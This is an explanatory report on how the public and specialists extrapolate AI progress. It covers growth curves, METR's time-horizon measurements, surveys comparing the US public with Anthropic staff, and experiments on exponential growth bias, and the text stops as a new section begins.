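# Public Perception of AI Progress and How People Extrapolate from Recent Technological Change

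## What does it mean to extrapolate AI progress?

Public perception of AI progress is the view that people outside the field hold of what artificial intelligence can do, how quickly it is improving and where it is heading. People usually base that view on changes they have noticed over the last year or two, rather than on technical measurements. They might see that a chatbot that used to botch arithmetic now writes working software, and expect similar improvement to continue. This is extrapolation, which means predicting future values by continuing a pattern seen in past values. Specialists also extrapolate, but they use charts. Gordon Moore, who helped found the chipmaker Intel, noticed that engineers were packing about twice as many components into the same area of a chip each year. He expected the doubling to continue, and his prediction became known as Moore's law. The nearest equivalent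 for AI is a chart from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The Indian Express, in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study it for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up.

People who extrapolate must choose which quantity to track and what kind of curve its past values lie on, and they often make both choices without noticing.

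### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. If it starts at $x_0$ and gains $c$ a year, then after $t$ years it stands at

$$x(t) = x_0 + ct$$

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so that the quantity doubles at regular intervals. With a yearly growth rate $g$,

$$x(t) = x_0(1+g)^t = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

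where $T$ is the doubling time. At 7% a year a quantity takes about ten years to double; at 100% a year it takes one. Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each doubling takes up the same height and the curve becomes a straight line.

Logistic growth is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling $K$:

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{x_0} - 1\right)2^{-t/T}}$$

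Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year at first. In one case it keeps doubling without limit, and in the other it cannot exceed 1,000. The linear column below shows the guess of someone who saw the quantity grow by 1 in the first year and expected it to grow by 1 every year after.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 31 |
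| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 506 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | about 970 |

By year 5 the linear guess is already too low by a factor of five. (Psychologists call the tendency to make such underestimates exponential growth bias.) But the exponential and logistic curves are only 3% apart, and most real measurements of AI have a larger error than that. The percentage gap between the two curves stays close to the share of the ceiling already reached. So an observer whose measurements are accurate to within 10% can't tell the curves apart until the quantity reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, around year 7. By about year 10 the exponential curve is twice as high as the logistic one, and by year 15 it is more than thirty times as high.

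The early points also don't show how high the ceiling is. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the value at year 5 from about 31.0 to 31.9, but it moves the value at year 15 from 970 to roughly 7,660. METR has this problem with its own data, and it fits an exponential trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, gives two reasons: METR has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings when a logistic curve is fitted from its left side alone. The difficulty of estimating a ceiling is a fair reason to leave it off the chart, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

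### Capability, adoption and impact

"AI progress" can refer to gains in capability, meaning what a system can do when tested. Capability can be measured by scores on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) or by the length of task a model can complete. "AI progress" can also refer to the computing power used in training, to adoption (how much people and firms use AI), or to impact (the resulting changes in work, the economy or society). These can change at very different speeds, and even one measure of capability can show progress while another shows none.

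AI progress can appear to stop when a test score nears its cap, because the score has to flatten however quickly the models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to computer science: 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, then 88.7% and 90.2% for OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025. The scores nearly levelled off after 2023 because the models were approaching the test's effective cap, which is about 93% since around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. METR's time horizon has no such cap. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Lee reports that it rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, over much the same years that MMLU scores levelled off.

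When AIs are given a newer, harder test, their scores start low again and don't continue the trend from the old test. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast how AIs will score in 2035, because nobody has yet written a test hard enough for them.

OpenAI has also published how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, perform about equally on this measure, while GPT-6.2 performs far better. Most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training. Someone who had only this chart at the end of 2025 would have wrongly predicted that the line would stay nearly flat.

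Self-reported gains in AI developers' productivity can also be much larger than the increase in the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one of the leading AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. Outsiders can check only part of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

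The best figures on the difference between capability and adoption come from inside OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its coding agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own) succeeded on an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours in March 2026, and on 46% in October. Usage grew far faster. The median researcher's daily use rose 62% between September and October alone, to $2,400 at list prices. But a company of AI researchers is a highly atypical workplace, and adoption elsewhere could easily lag capability.

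### How METR measures the time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can score automatically. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The curve is logistic, like the growth curve above, but it falls from near-certain success on tasks of a few seconds to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons are based on how long the tasks take people, not on how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish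 the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. For GPT-5, METR's first estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, set out on the day's results. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $d$ the length of a task, the fitted curve has the form

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + (d/h)^{\beta}}$$

and those two figures pin down $\beta$ at about 0.8. The same curve then implies success on about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. A headline of "two hours" is one point on a long slope. Nor does 50% mean a coin toss on every task: among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

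METR revised its measurements in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170, and puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, mostly because the tasks had changed. The doubling time depends on where the fit begins:

| Models included | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
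|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
| 2024 onward | 89 days |

Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. All three come from largely the same data, and someone extrapolating in good faith could choose any of them.

Later models are at the limit of what the method can measure. In February 2026 METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little left to set an upper bound on its ability. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have moved an early estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam's *The Most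 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about 4 hours for the same model at the 80% threshold.

Harder tasks would help, but measuring their length requires timing people as they do them. In the revised suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human times; the other lengths are estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

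A subtler problem with measuring task difficulty by human time is that equal multiples of it may not be equal steps for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a straight line on METR's chart can hide such differences.

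### From a trend line to a prediction about society

Someone who sees a chart of rising AI performance and concludes that AI will soon take over office work has judged what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, and how that will affect society. They could be right about any one of these and badly wrong about the others.

The current level of AI ability is harder to estimate than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is less affected because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the slope unchanged. The kind of task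 makes an even bigger difference. Using company data on real research work, Naam finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with METR's 4 hours. Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project would be quicker. Some of it is surely because real work is messier than a test with an automatic score.

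METR has begun to test AI models on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results, published in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of them. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier clearly below it. METR expects it to remain hard to establish how fast models are improving at such tasks.

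METR's chart has no data on AI's effects on society, so readers draw their own conclusions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how posts that share the chart tend to imply or state that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses the same numbers more carefully. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons and extends it to the dates at which the horizon would reach a human workday, a 40-hour week, a month and a 2,000-hour year. It presents those dates as conditional on the trend continuing and states that they do not forecast when software products will lose their buyers. METR likewise denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software and related fields and suit a newcomer with no background on the project, whereas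 most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no score that a computer can check.

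## How fast does the public think AI is moving?

People answering surveys about AI usually rely on what they have used, read or heard, because they have no chart to consult. Pollsters have asked them whether AI is advancing too quickly, when it will change their own lives, and when it will be able to do particular tasks. The answers sometimes seem to contradict one another, in large part because of the questions asked.

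### Is AI advancing "too quickly"?

The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Of those surveyed, 63% said "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% weren't sure.

"Too quickly" is a value judgement that compares AI's pace with the pace a person would like. Someone who thinks AI is improving slowly can still answer "too quickly" if they think lawmakers are even slower, and someone who expects AI to outdo every scientist by 2030 can answer "about the right pace" because they look forward to it. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, so distrust of regulators may account for some of the 63%. We therefore can't infer from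 Pew's figure how fast people think AI is improving, or when they expect it to reach any particular level of ability.

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks opinion on AI, asked a nationally representative US sample a similar question in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It found that 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. The share who think AI is moving too fast has probably grown since then, but the two organisations used different samples and wording, so the 14-point difference is not a precise measure of the change. Small changes in wording can affect the answers a lot. The Sentience Institute also cites a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. In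 a more detailed version of the question, 72% still preferred to slow it down, but 15% preferred to speed it up.

### When will AI change people's own lives?

Rainie and Anderson (2026) asked about timing more directly in *Human Purpose in Peril*. In their poll of US adults for Elon University, from 14 to 18 May 2026, 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, 45% expected it to do so within five years, and 16% expected that it would never significantly affect them.

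These are predictions about AI's impact, which can differ from the same person's view of its capability. A retired carpenter could believe that AI will soon do better research than most scientists and still reasonably expect their own daily life to stay much the same.

The poll may also have reached people who use AI more than most. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. In February, Pew found that only 49% ever used a chatbot. Three months of growth could hardly explain that gap, so either the two questions counted different things or the samples differed. If the samples differed, the 63% who reported or expected a heavy influence on their routine is probably too high for the country as a whole.

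### How Anthropic's staff and the US public differ

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the US public's expectations of AI with those of Anthropic's staff. According to NDTV, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026 and weighted their answers to represent the country. Anthropic polled its staff between 9 and 12 August, and 1,334 responded.

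The public survey asked when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). The easiest was writing routine emails and the hardest was making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian account of the results, *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The table below combines figures from Sacher and colleagues and TecnoAndroid.

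| Belief | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will never be able to do a given task | 19% to 40%, depending on the task | 2% at most |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
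| AI could do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |

The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today, especially on the harder tasks, but they disagree about what it will be able to do next. Among the public, the share who think AI will be able to do the scientific study in 2027 is about 13 points higher than the share who think it can now. Among staff, the difference is about 65 points. TecnoAndroid concludes that the groups disagree mostly about the shape of AI's progress curve.

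That may be right, but US adults who use AI at work and Anthropic staff agree less about the present than it seems. Even if they give similar answers about what AI can do, they differ about how useful it is. 26% of the US adults say that a task well suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Equal percentages also don't show that the two groups are equally informed. Judging whether an AI could run and publish a study is easier if you know what that involves, and most people have never done it.

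#### People who answer "never"

People who answer "never" expect AI's abilities to level off, as on a logistic curve, before it can make a Nobel-level discovery, whereas people who answer 2045 expect slower progress than Anthropic's staff do. Hearing that AI has improved quickly in recent years therefore needn't change the minds of those who answer "never". Their reasons may also have nothing to do with trends, for example if they believe that scientific insight requires a human mind.

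A single figure for "the public" hides this division. A large minority rules out some of the tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* finds that around 10% of respondents hold views in line with the most extreme of three economic scenarios, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work better than people by 2030.

The typical respondent still expects a lot of change. Korinek and colleagues built a model that projects the economy's path from answers about AI's abilities, adoption, autonomy and productivity, and about how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. With the median US adult's answers, growth in gross domestic product (GDP) reaches 5.4% in 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey. US growth last year was 2.2%. The median staff member's answers give 17.1%, a rate that would double the economy in under four and a half years.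 That is faster than the 15% in the model's own extreme scenario, which some of the economists who reviewed the work thought was better read as a thought experiment. Respondents did not forecast these growth rates themselves, and many might be surprised by what their answers imply.

#### How much depends on using AI

People who use AI expect more from it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% think it will be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never tried it, according to TecnoAndroid. Among Anthropic staff the figure is 96%. It's hard to know what causes this pattern. Using AI might persuade people that it is improving quickly, but people who already expect a lot from AI are also more likely to try it, and people in office jobs have more chances to use it.

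Differences in jobs explain some of the gap between the share of their own work that US workers expect AI to be able to do and the share that Anthropic's staff expect. IT之家 notes that the US workforce includes far more people in manual and service jobs than Anthropic does, and that workers in trades, production and transport expect AI to take over the smallest share of their work. But the gap stays large among people in similar jobs. Americans in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them expect 40%. That 40% is only 12 points above the 28% for all US workers, and still 35 points below the 75% for Anthropic's staff.

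Anthropic's staff don't seem to take the 75% to mean that the company will need fewer people. NDTV reports that 95% of them expect its headcount to grow within a year. But among both staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher national unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link is very similar in the two groups. This suggests that the groups largely agree about what capable AI would do to jobs and differ mainly over how capable it will be.

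The polls so far cover only the United States. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and described their expectations about the pace of progress as "strikingly consistent" regardless of location, profession or experience. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 14% thought AI could do 60% to 90% of their tasks and around 4% thought it could do their entire job, while about 26% expected it to take over most of their work within 12 months. However, people who chose to use Claude are a poor guide to any country's population, and their agreement across locations could easily come from what they have in common as users.

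#### A higher figure in September

Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, and 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August, NDTV reports. With samples this large, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about 1.5 points, or somewhat more after allowing for the weighting, so the five-point rise is probably not just noise. Opinion may have shifted in response to news about AI, or the September sample may have differed in some way that the weights didn't correct. Either way, two surveys a month apart are too few to establish a trend.

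### Why do Anthropic's staff expect faster progress?

IT之家 points out that Anthropic's staff often get to try unreleased models and have larger budgets for using AI. If they have already used the next model, they have seen one more step of progress than the public has. TecnoAndroid doubts that access explains much, because it should also affect judgements of the present, on which the two groups nearly agree. But this depends on how staff understood "AI today". If they took it to mean the products on sale, they would answer much as the public does about the present, and would use what they knew about unreleased models only when asked about 2027 or 2030.

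They have also watched their own workplace change unusually fast. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic's engineers tripled the number of lines of code they produced in a month after coding agents arrived. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, but engineers would notice a change that large. The median staff member estimated that AI already does 51% of the work needed to build a frontier model, and expected this to reach 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030. After a jump like that, they have good reason to expect more, but they could also be giving a few remarkable months too much weight.

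In METR's October assessment, staff reported productivity gains far larger than the measured speed-up in benchmark scores, so their sense of their own speed is unreliable. Anyone who extrapolated from it would probably expect too much.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the researchers behind the survey, argues that the staff's views are useful as early notice of what may happen elsewhere. He estimates that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, according to IT之家. His argument is plausible for other software companies but less convincing for a hospital or a building firm, where much of the work is physical and new tools have to fit around older systems and rules.

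Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude and its value depends heavily on what people expect AI to be able to do. Its researchers designed the survey, although Morning Consult helped to field it. This doesn't make the public figures wrong, and the company gains little from publishing that most of its staff expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, up from 4.2% now. The interest matters more for the staff's own answers. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they work with colleagues who believe the same. The 91% of staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery have first-hand evidence that outsiders lack, but the staff's 1,334 forecasts aren't independent of one another.

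A third group, 23,075 visitors to the Anthropic Institute's website, chose to fill in the questionnaire. Their answers implied GDP growth of 12.5% in 2030, between the public's 5.4% and the Anthropic staff's 17.1%. These visitors aren't, as a group, Anthropic employees, so people can have high expectations without working there. But they sought out a page about AI's effect on the economy, and people who do that probably expect the effect to be large.

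### The much earlier dates in the AIMS survey

The public looks far more cautious than AI developers in the August 2026 results, but much less so in the 2023 AIMS survey. In that survey, the Sentience Institute asked US adults when three kinds of AI would be created. The median answers were 2 years (about 2025) for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 5 years (about 2028) for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

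The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed the same year, 2023, gave much later dates. Their combined estimate was a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

The AIMS dates are also hard to reconcile with the newer survey of the public, from August 2026, in which only 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A superintelligence could presumably make such a discovery, so someone who expected superintelligence by 2028 should also expect the discovery by 2030. The surveys asked such different questions that the results could differ even if nobody changed their mind. Americans may have become more sceptical after three years of using chatbots that make mistakes, although AI improved a great deal over those years.

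#### Undefined terms

AIMS gave respondents the names of the three kinds of AI without definitions because the Sentience Institute wanted to record how people understand the words. Many researchers use "artificial general intelligence" for a system that matches people at nearly all mental work. Someone new to the phrase could reasonably think it means a program that can talk about any subject, which ChatGPT could already do in 2023. The median respondent expected AGI three years before human-level AI, which fits this reading. The median date for AGI has now passed, and whether that respondent was wrong depends on what they meant by "general".

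The answers for human-level AI and superintelligence may be identical simply because five is a round number. People who are unsure of a date might well choose it for anything that sounds advanced but not remote.

Definitions also matter to hobbyist and professional forecasters. In late 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in August 2032 under one demanding definition and in 2026 under a weaker one. They expected superintelligence about two years after the weaker version, which would put it some four years before the more demanding version. The questions used different criteria, and the combined answers were inconsistent.

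Anthropic's survey asked about specific tasks, which leaves less room for this kind of confusion, but people can still disagree about which discoveries deserve a Nobel Prize and how much human help an AI is allowed.

#### Medians and shares

The AIMS result is a median date, while the Anthropic result is the share of people who expect something by a fixed date. These two measures can give very different impressions of the same answers, especially if many people say "never".

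The public could look either doubtful or confident about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, depending on how a pollster treats "never" answers. In the whole sample, 39% expected the discovery by 2030, so the median answer falls after that date. But if 22% said "never" and everyone else named a date, a pollster who left out the "never" answers would find that half of the remaining respondents (39 out of 78) expected it by 2030, and could report that "the median respondent expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030". If more than 22% said "never", the median would be earlier still. The "never" share ranged from 19% to 40% across the eight tasks, and it would be surprising if the share for the hardest task were near the bottom of that range.

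The 39% is a share of respondents, not the probability that the public assigns to such a discovery by 2030. If every respondent thought the chance by 2030 was 40% and named the year in which the discovery would become more likely than not, they would all name 2031 or later, and the reported share would be zero.

#### Fixed dates and fixed probabilities

Surveys that do ask for probabilities can fix the date and ask how likely something is by then, or fix the probability and ask for the year in which it will be reached. Suppose that someone at the end of 2026 sees a 10% chance each year that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery, if it hasn't made one already. Their probability that it will happen within $t$ years is

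$$F(t) = 1 - 0.9^{t}$$

If a pollster asks how likely the discovery is by the end of 2030, the consistent answer is $F(4)$, or about 34%. If the pollster asks by what year the chance reaches 50%, the answer is 2033. If the pollster asks which single year is most likely, the answer is 2027, because the discovery can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before. A newspaper could accurately report this one belief as "unlikely by 2030", "expected by 2033" or "most likely next year".

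Few respondents would do this arithmetic, so their answers to the different questions may not be consistent. A date in a question may suggest that the pollster thinks it plausible, and someone with no firm view may then give it a fairly high probability to be safe. People asked to name a year get no such hint and fall back on round numbers such as five or ten years. A poll's date for advanced AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact question, the permitted answers and how the pollster handled people who said "never".

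## How well do people extend a rising trend?

Polls record what people expect, but not how they formed those expectations from what they had already seen. Psychologists have studied how people extrapolate for half a century by showing them a series of numbers or a graph and asking them to continue it. None of the experiments below involves AI. But in most of them, unlike in any AI survey, the experimenters chose the curve, so they could compare each guess with a correct answer, or at least with the answer they considered correct.

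### The pollution experiment of 1975

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first such experiment in 1975. They gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive guess at the index in 1979, the tenth year. The numbers are the first five powers of $e$, rounded, so each is roughly 2.7 times the one before. Five more years at that rate would bring the index to $e^{10}$, or about 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that 90% of their subjects guessed less than half of that.

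They fitted a simple model to the answers, which Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) restated in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If a series follows $y = e^{bx}$, it grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ at each step. People continue it as though the factor were

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

with $\alpha$ at 1 or a little above and $\beta$ typically below 0.2. Someone with accurate beliefs would have both at 1. For the pollution index $b$ is 1, so a $\beta$ of 0.2 turns a yearly factor of 2.72 into one of 1.22. A person who fits this description has watched the index nearly triple each year and expects it to rise by about 22% a year from then on, reaching only about 400 in the tenth year.

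Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, warns researchers against trusting the experiment, which they cite more and more often. Hamann calls it "seriously flawed" and treats it as an example of how readily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics.

The 90% figure depends heavily on taking 22,026 as the right answer. A subject who judged the yearly factor to be 2.36, only 13% too low, would have guessed about 10,800 and landed among the 90%. The rounded numbers make that misjudgement easy, since the step from 3 to 7 is a factor of just 2.33. The five numbers don't imply exponential growth either, because a polynomial found by taking repeated differences fits all five exactly. It gives 4,353 for the tenth year, a fifth of the "correct" value. A subject could also reasonably doubt that any real pollution index would nearly triple every year for a decade.

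So the 90% is the share of people who fell well short of one particular continuation, and some of them may have had a good reason. But this doesn't invalidate the whole finding. If the fitted model is roughly right, typical guesses were in the hundreds, far below even the polynomial's 4,353.

Later experiments also found underestimation. Keren, who compared people in different countries, considered the underestimation well documented and thought the open question was how people arrive at their low answers. Wagenaar's group and Keren assumed that people recognise exponential growth but misjudge its rate. Jones disagreed, arguing that a polynomial fits people's answers better, which would mean people misjudge the kind of curve.

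More data points don't seem to help people extrapolate, according to Wagenaar and Timmers. Presenting a rising series as its inverse does help. Population growth, for instance, can be described as a shrinking amount of land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people continued falling series far more accurately than rising ones, and about a quarter of them met the exponential standard when the series came as numbers.

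People also make this error with growth rates they see in the news. Mother Jones (2009) reported on a study that asked how big an economy would be after growing 5% a year for 25 years. The answer is about 3.4 times its starting size. Around 90% of participants guessed too low, and only 10% to 15% gave an answer between half and double the true value. On these figures, most participants did worse than if they had thought linearly, as psychologists often say people do. Adding 5% of the starting size each year for 25 years gives 2.25 times the starting size, which is within that range. The magazine's writer guessed too high. He thought the economy would double in 12 years and so quadruple in 25, but doubling at 5% takes 14 years.

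### Growth rates and doubling times

People's answers depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested 227 students in Switzerland on 25 and 26 March 2020, when exponential growth was in the news because of the first wave of the coronavirus. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and most of the rest studied subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. Each student read about a country with 974 infections and estimated the number after 30 days without using a calculator. Half saw the daily growth rate and half saw the doubling time, which describe the same growth apart from small rounding differences.

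| Growth as described to students | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

Knowing the doubling time makes the calculation much easier. A number that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, which multiplies it by 1,024, so 974 becomes about a million. Someone who knows only the daily rate has to multiply by 1.26 thirty times. Many students probably did something closer to addition. Starting at 974 and adding 26% of 974 thirty times gives about 8,600, which is much closer than a million to the median answer of 15,000.

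But doubling times don't remove the error when growth is fast. The median student given a doubling time still guessed about a quarter of the true number. When growth was slow, the median guess in the same format was slightly too high, and most students did not underestimate. So people don't always underestimate exponential growth, even in an experiment designed to find the bias.

Knowing that the bias exists is also not enough to avoid it. When Schonger and Sele asked how most other participants had answered the fast-growth question, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said "too low" or "far too low". Many of these students must have answered too low themselves.

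The students found it even harder to judge the effect of slowing the growth. Cutting growth from 26% a day to 9% would prevent about 985,000 of the million infections, but most students gave far smaller numbers, whether they were given growth rates or doubling times. Schonger and Sele's earlier report on the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compares these answers with the same students' separate estimates for fast and slow growth. Among those who saw the question about the cut first, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two estimates. Their underestimates of the growth therefore don't fully explain why they underestimated the benefit of slowing it. A reader who hears that METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days rather than every 196 could well have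 the same trouble seeing how much that matters over five years.

Questions about time are easier. The same report found that when students judged how long growth would take, rather than the number of cases, the share who erred in the usual direction fell to 42% with growth rates and 21% with doubling times. This makes sense, because if cases double every three days, guessing half the true number is equivalent to being off by only three days.

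### Graphs and their scales

Perhaps people do badly with strings of numbers but would see the pattern in a graph. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested this by asking 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. Some pointed to where the next value would fall and others named a number. The experimenters also varied the noise in the data and whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic.

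People extended straight lines precisely and with hardly any bias. They consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they answered by pointing or by naming a number, so arithmetic alone can't explain the error. The underestimates were smaller when the curve had no noise, when the axis was logarithmic and when the participant knew more mathematics. Ciccione and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model of an otherwise good observer who occasionally mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upward but falls increasingly behind. This result revives part of Jones's case against Wagenaar. The failing is also much milder than the 1975 experiment suggested, since these observers saw that growth was speeding up but sometimes picked the wrong kind of curve.

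*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about the axis using epidemic curves. People's estimates were much more accurate from logarithmic charts than from linear ones, and were on average close to correct for growth of around 31%. On linear charts, people underestimated most when the chart also included an epidemic at a more advanced stage. Such a chart needs an axis with a larger range, which makes the early part of a new outbreak look flat.

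Other researchers have found that logarithmic axes confuse people, including professional ecologists. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), an experiment with 95 students in Lithuania, offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. The students saw made-up daily coronavirus cases for three countries on either a logarithmic or a linear axis. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic axis and 60% with the linear one. When asked to read off the number of cases on a given day, only 42% were right with the logarithmic axis, compared with 86% with the linear one. Many students read a point halfway between the logarithmic axis's marks for 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it was about 300.

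Logarithmic charts help people see where a quantity is going but make it harder to see how large it is. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, although they gained more from a short lesson on reading the charts.

### Correcting people about the coronavirus

The best evidence that misjudging exponential growth matters outside the laboratory comes from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). The paper reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

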